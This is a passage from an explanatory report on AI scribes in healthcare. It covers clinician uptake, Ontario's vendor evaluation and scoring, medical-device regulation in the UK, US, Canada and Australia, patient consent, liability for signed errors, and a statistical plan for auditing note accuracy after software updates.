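The type of visit matters too. Stanford physicians found the scribe most helpful when the patient had one simple problem, such as a sore throat. Several avoided it with patients who didn't speak English, and 17 of the 21 comments on accessibility were negative. At Pennsylvania, a clinician expected little benefit in obstetrics, where visits already follow templates and the main chore is updating the problem list. At Cleveland Clinic, 85% of the clinicians trained in the main wave of the rollout used the scribe at least once, compared with 73% in the last wave, which included the most complex specialties.

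UK GPs who stopped using AI scribes mostly did so for reasons other than a lack of benefit. Of the 136 past users whom Derksen and colleagues surveyed, 32% cited a lack of support from their practice and 28% cited legal liability. Only 10% said they saw too little benefit, and 65% intended to use a scribe again. This suggests that many UK clinicians who stopped would benefit from a scribe if somebody else took responsibility for approving it.

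The remaining users are therefore a selected group, and a survey of them will show better results than a survey of everyone offered the tool. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 70% of 141 GPs using a scribe said it reduced their mental workload during consultations. Even so, 27% of them reported symptoms of burnout. The survey has no earlier figures for the same GPs, so it can't show whether that share had fallen.

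### Resignations, sick leave and the second year

No study appears to have counted resignations or days of sick leave among clinicians with and without a scribe. The closest evidence is from Cleveland Clinic, where *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* reports that 60% of users agreed the scribe had made them more likely to stay in practice. Boose told MedCity News that several clinicians planned to delay retirement or keep working full time because of it. But people do not always act on such intentions. The paper also has co-authors from the vendor, Ambience, and gives no figures for clinicians without a scribe.

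Follow-up is also short. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) compared six published evaluations of scribes in routine use, and the longest, at Kaiser Permanente, lasted about 12 months. Cleveland Clinic has more than a year of data on use and reports that established users recorded 70% of their eligible visits. But it counts only people who have used the scribe at least 50 times as established users, which leaves out anyone who gave up early.

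Resignations are hard to study because few clinicians leave in any one year. If 5% normally resign and a scribe cut that to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 clinicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than any trial so far has enrolled, but large health systems already hold the personnel records such a study would need. Olson and colleagues cite estimates that each physician who leaves costs $800,000 to $1.3 million.

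## Choosing, regulating and monitoring a tool

A hospital or clinic that wants an AI scribe has to test the products, find out which laws apply, tell its patients, train its staff and keep checking the notes after the software is in use. Few buyers publish how they did this. Ontario is an exception because its auditor examined the province's purchase and published the scoring.

### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

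Ontario's Ministry of Health started a program to get AI scribes to family doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and other clinicians. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of 20 approved vendors, which took effect in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how vendors got onto the list.

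Vendors first had to declare that their products met a set of requirements. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points. To test accuracy, it sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran these through their scribes unsupervised and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health checked the notes and found errors in those from all 20 approved vendors.

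| Error | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The note named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| The note contained invented content, such as "no masses found" or blood tests nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| Key details of the patient's mental health were missing from at least one of the two notes | 17 |
| Such details were missing from both notes | 6 |

The auditor did not name the vendors, so doctors can't look up their own product. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. If each note had a 31% chance of containing an error, as in Fox and colleagues' audit, nearly half of the scribes would have produced two clean notes. The Ontario recordings were probably harder than average, or the evaluators counted more things as errors. But the vendors could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note, which would make the scribes look better than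 they are. The evaluators saw unedited drafts, so the test doesn't show how many of these errors a doctor would have left in the signed note.

The weight that accuracy carried is harder to defend.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share | Average of the approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including controls on bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
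| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Templates, languages and handling of several speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum score on any criterion. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have reached 407 points, while one with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else to reach 371.

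Supply Ontario's rules also let vendors promise to provide security documents later. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside security audit or certificate, and five supplied no assessment of threats and privacy risks. Vendors had to describe their controls for bias but did not have to provide test results.

In its reply, Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria already gave them enough. That is a weak defense, because vendors passed the mandatory stage by declaring that they met the requirements. The agency did agree to set minimum scores and require results of bias tests in future purchases, and it has written yearly security reports into its current contracts. It was vaguer about two other changes, saying it would look into whether scribes can make clinicians confirm that they have reviewed a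 note and would "consider" live demonstrations. The government says it has already acted on some of the recommendations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), and the auditor will check progress after two and five years.

Ontario's doctors don't have to choose an AI scribe from the approved list. But as Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* points out, they were assured that the products on it met provincial requirements. Journalists later found that one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who did not exist.

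Another buyer could avoid most of these problems cheaply. Its own staff should run each test recording once, and it should reject any product that fails on accuracy, whatever its other scores. The recordings should include a prescription and a conversation about mental health, since most of the Ontario vendors' products made mistakes on those.

### When a scribe counts as a medical device

The Ontario auditor cited England as an example to follow. In April 2025, NHS England had told hospitals and practices to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. This is the lowest risk class, and manufacturers declare their own compliance with the rules. An outside body must certify devices in Class IIa and above.

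The UK changed course on July 29, 2026, eleven weeks after the audit came out. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance under which most scribes are not medical devices. A product is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising determine that purpose. The guidance gives nine examples.

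| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | No |
| Summarizes it for the clinician to edit | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary, using the patient's record as well | No |
| Sorts facts into medication or problem lists for the clinician to confirm | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
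| Only summarizes, but the advertising claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses from dictation and test results | Yes |
| Saves notes without review and orders tests on its own | Yes |

For the woman with the cough, a scribe could therefore remind the doctor that no answer about allergies is on record, because reminders about missing data count as administrative help. If the scribe combined the cough with the swollen ankles and suggested heart failure, it would be a device. If it also gave a probability of heart failure for the doctor to act on, it would probably fall into Class IIa.

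A manufacturer can't avoid medical device rules with a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if its sales material implies the opposite. Inventing a sentence in a note doesn't make a scribe a medical device, but the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against known faults such as fabrication.

The new position distinguishes summarizing from advising, a clear break with NHS England's earlier position. The second version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* treated plain transcription as probably outside medical device law but summaries written by generative AI as probably inside it. NHS England also required Class I registration for a place on its national list of scribe suppliers.

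The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objects that summarizing already involves judgment, because the software selects what is important enough to keep and doctors later rely on that selection. The college also warns that similar products could face different rules because their makers advertise them differently, as the MHRA's own example of the advertised summarizer shows. It fears that clinicians and hospitals will carry more of the blame for errors, where a device manufacturer would previously have shared it.

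techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) gives the view of the technology industry's trade association. It calls the earlier device status a cautious interim measure and argues that a note-writing tool should not face the same requirements as software that reads medical images. It also points out that hospitals may still insist on device registration when they buy.

The college is right that selecting facts is a clinical judgment, and the omissions described earlier show what can go wrong. But Class I registration was a weak safeguard, since nobody outside the company had to test the notes. England has mainly lost the duties that follow registration, such as the manufacturer's obligation to keep monitoring its product. Buyers can write those duties into a contract, but small practices are the least likely to manage it.

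### The commission's blueprint

The guidance may change. An independent National Commission that the MHRA set up in 2025 published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026. They include staged approval of new AI models, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner plates for new drivers. The commission also wants continuous monitoring of devices in use, public access to safety information about each device, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

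Two recommendations matter more for scribes. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants an updated definition of a medical device and considers self-declared Class I status a poor guide to a product's risks and benefits. The commission also wants contracts to state which risks the manufacturer controls and which the health provider controls, so that frontline staff don't carry all the responsibility. Most of the monitoring proposals cover only medical devices, so they would not apply to a scribe that only summarizes unless the definition changes.

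The UK government's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, published on October 6, 2026, accepted all 44 recommendations. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*. It believes their effects on patient safety are not fully understood.

### The United States, Canada and Australia

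A 2016 US law excluded software for administrative support and for keeping patient records from the definition of a medical device, so a scribe that only drafts notes normally needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can also choose not to regulate low-risk products. It does not expect manufacturers of some tools that technically meet the device definition to register or submit an application (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

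Other agencies cover parts of what remains. According to HIT Consultant (2025), in mid-2025 the health department's civil rights office enforced privacy law for any tool that handled patients' information, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive marketing. Developers of certified EHRs had to disclose what their built-in AI tools were for and how they worked, but this duty did not extend to third-party tools. Buyers may therefore get less information about a third-party scribe than about one built into an EHR.

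Health Canada, the federal regulator, also looks at whether software has a medical purpose, so a scribe that only documents visits generally falls outside device rules. Provincial law therefore matters more. Ontario has a health privacy law and, since January 2025, an act that lets the government regulate how public bodies use AI. The list of approved scribes is optional, so a clinic can buy a product that nobody in government has reviewed.

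Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, classifies scribes in nearly the same way as the MHRA. A scribe that only transcribes and summarizes is not a medical device, but it becomes one if it proposes a diagnosis or treatment the clinician did not state. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) reviewed whether Australian health law needs strengthening for AI and considered non-regulatory measures.

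In all four countries, buyers can't assume that a regulator has checked the notes. They should get a written list of the product's functions, including any the vendor has switched off, and compare each one with the local definition of a medical device.

### Telling patients, and keeping the recording

In England, clinicians don't need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, but they have to be open about using it, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). However, in a poll of 4,039 adults that Healthwatch England commissioned in April 2026, 81% wanted professionals to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent before using it. Another 11% wanted to be able to opt out but not to give consent each time.

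Comfort depended heavily on the subject of the visit.

| Subject of the conversation | Comfortable with a scribe |
|---|---|
| Routine health check | 48% |
| Sexual health | 29% |
| Mental health | 28% |
| Domestic abuse | 23% |

Overall, 38% supported the government's plan to introduce scribes across the health service and 37% opposed it, but strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 21% to 11%. Explanation seems to help, as 63% said that being told how their data is used would make them more comfortable, and 58% said the same about being told how the technology works in their care.

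Of the 2,795 poll respondents who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe, so most were judging a tool they had never knowingly encountered. In the UCLA trial, where physicians asked patients directly, fewer than one in ten declined. But refusing a doctor face to face is harder than ticking a box in a poll, and Healthwatch England worries that patients who dislike the scribe will keep quiet about sensitive problems. It recommends telling people when they book and switching the scribe off for sensitive topics on request. A poster in the waiting room is not enough, because patients may misunderstand what a scribe is. One contributor's father thought another doctor would be joining the conversation. A clinician could say: "This software records us and drafts my notes. I check them, and I can turn it off at any point."

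Recording laws can make consent compulsory. US federal law lets one participant in a conversation record it, and most states follow that rule. California and about ten other states require everyone's agreement, which would include any relative or interpreter taking part in a consultation. In November 2025 a patient of Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, filed a proposed class action alleging that a scribe had recorded his visit without his permission and that his note included a statement that he had agreed. A consent statement added to every note by default is not evidence that the patient agreed, and a false one makes matters worse. The clinician should add the statement herself after asking the patient.

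Hospitals also have to decide how long to keep the audio. Deleting it early protects patients if someone breaks into the system, but without the recording, an auditor has only the transcript, and nobody can settle a later dispute about what the patient said. A reasonable compromise is to keep audio long enough for a monthly audit, perhaps 60 days, and tell patients so. Hospitals that store audio also have to handle patients' requests for copies. The recordings may be incomplete, because some scribes discard sound that the software treats as unimportant when they compress the audio. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that experts see this as one of the main problems with the tools.

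Where the data goes needs proof as well. Supply Ontario accepted vendors' word that they stored and processed everything in Canada.

### Training, and tools nobody approved

In September 2024, a former staff member's transcription tool recorded a meeting at an Ontario hospital where staff discussed patients, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The hospital had not approved the tool. A hospital that forbids scribes without offering one may see more such incidents, because clinicians can install a free app in minutes. Staff should know which product the organization has approved and how to report a problem with it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells professionals to check a product's approval and the local rules before using it.

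Training usually covers how to start the recording and edit a template. In the joint letter accompanying the new guidance, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA ask boards to make sure that staff also understand the tool's limitations and the risk of automation bias. As a practical exercise, a hospital could give each new user ten drafts with their recordings, plant an error in four of the drafts, and afterwards show the user which errors they missed. This would take about an hour and give the hospital its own estimate of how many errors its clinicians catch.

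### Who answers for a signed error

The clinician who signs a note is responsible for its contents, whoever or whatever drafted it. The joint letter repeats this for England, and every other rule described here depends on it. But responsibility for the note does not determine who pays compensation if a patient is harmed.

Suppose the woman with the cough has a severe reaction to the sulfa antibiotic that the urologist prescribed, relying on the wrong allergy note. Her lawyer would look first at the doctor who signed the note, which recorded an answer she had not given. The urologist might share the blame for not asking her again. The hospital might too, because it chose the scribe and trained the doctor. In the second version of its guidance, NHS England warned that NHS organizations may be liable for claims arising from AI products, particularly where they can't delegate their duty of care.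 The vendor might also be liable, but its contract may cap what it owes or exclude clinical errors, so a buyer should read that clause first.

The electronic evidence could help either side. If the hospital still has the recording, it would show that the patient's answer was inaudible. The audit log could show that the doctor had the note open for eight seconds before signing.

Courts do not yet appear to have ruled on a malpractice claim over a scribe's mistake. The Sharp case concerns consent to recording, so a ruling in it would not settle who is liable for a wrong note. This uncertainty is part of the reason some UK GPs stopped using scribes.

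The Ontario auditor recommended that scribes require clinicians to confirm they have reviewed a note before it goes into the record. This would clearly show who is responsible for each note, but it may do little for accuracy, because people quickly learn to click through a box that appears 20 times a day. It would be better to have clinicians confirm the drugs, doses and allergies one by one.

### Changes nobody announces

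A test before purchase covers one version of the software. Vendors can replace the language model or rewrite the prompt overnight, and these changes can make the tool much better or much worse, as changes to the prompt did in Asgari and colleagues' experiments.

To guard against updates that make the drafts worse, the Wisconsin team checked every two weeks how long clinicians spent on notes and how much they used the scribe. If the drafts get worse, clinicians will spend longer correcting them or stop using the software, and both changes show up in the logs.

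A hospital could set up such a check with a control chart. Suppose clinicians average 6.0 minutes per note, and the two-week averages normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 minutes. Staff would investigate any average above 6.6 or below 5.4 minutes, which is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Chance alone would produce such a value about once in 370 checks. The check costs almost nothing, and it would also pick up the hospital's own mistakes, such as a badly designed note template.

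Logs don't show errors that clinicians miss, however. If an update made the scribe leave out allergies, the notes would be slightly shorter and quicker to read, and the chart would show an improvement. Somebody therefore has to compare notes with recordings. Some vendors do this. A manager at the UK company Accurx says in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that the company reviews a random sample of notes every month. That is useful, but NHS England told organizations in its guidance to collect and analyze monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

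An update that adds suggested diagnoses may also change a scribe's legal status from office tool to medical device. Under the joint letter, boards should review any such change and secure contract rights to audit the product and deal with problems, including when the vendor updates the AI model. The most useful contract clause would require notice of each update, and a second would let the hospital go back to the previous version.

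### A sample audit plan

The size of the audit depends on how small a rise in errors the hospital wants to notice. Suppose a quarter of drafts contain an error now, and it wants to know if that becomes 35%. The number of notes to review before and after the change is roughly

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one. The factor 6.18 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Here

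n = 6.18 × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.65] / 0.10² = 6.18 × 0.415 / 0.01 ≈ 257

The table shows other cases, with ten minutes of a reviewer's time per note.

| Share of drafts with an error before | After | Notes in each sample | Hours per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 257 | 43 |
| 25% | 30% | About 980 | 163 |
| 5% (serious errors) | 10% | 340 | 57 |
| 5% (serious errors) | 7% | About 1,740 | 290 |

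A hospital has the resources for the first and perhaps the third. No single hospital's audit can detect a small rise in serious errors, which is a good reason to pool results across a region.

Waiting for 257 new notes after every suspected change would be slow, so the plan combines a large first sample with a small monthly one.

| When | What staff review | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| During the pilot | 257 random drafts, to establish the starting rate | The rate is higher than the hospital is willing to accept |
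| Every two weeks | Time in note and use of the scribe, from the logs | An average falls outside the control limits |
| Every month | 50 random drafts | 19 or more contain an error |
| Every month | 20 drafts from visits with interpreters, strong accents or speech disorders | The same kind of error keeps coming back |
| After each announced update | New notes from the recordings used to choose the product | A serious error appears that the old version did not make |

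The limit of 19 is based on a starting rate of 25%, at which a sample of 50 notes would contain 12 or 13 flawed ones on average. At that rate, the count would reach 19 or more by chance in about 3% of months, or roughly one false alarm every three years. If the true rate rose to 35%, the count would have a 38% chance of reaching the limit in any given month and a 76% chance of reaching it at least once within three months. If the pilot finds a different starting rate, the hospital has to recalculate the limit.

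The monthly reviews would take about 12 hours. Reviewers should draw the notes at random from all recorded visits, because clinicians who pick their own will choose memorable ones. They should compare each draft with the audio, then check whether the clinician corrected every error in the signed version. If errors in the drafts rise, the hospital should raise it with the vendor, but it has to deal with a fall in the share of errors that clinicians correct itself. Any serious error in a signed note needs correcting at once, whatever the month's total.

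The written definition of an error has to stay the same from month to month, because a change in the reviewers' instructions can change the measured error rate more than any update to the scribe would. A vendor's update to an LLM that screens notes for the reviewers can also change the rate, so the hospital should have the updated LLM rescore an old batch before trusting a new trend.

Replaying old recordings is the most sensitive check for the effort involved. The patients, accents and background noise are identical, so any difference comes from the software or from chance variation between runs. Running each recording twice would show how large that variation is. If the hospital used acted visits for its first test, the check needs no audio from patients.

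A practice with five doctors can't spend 12 hours a month reviewing notes. It could review ten notes a month and combine its results with those of neighboring practices that use the same product, as long as they all define errors the same way.
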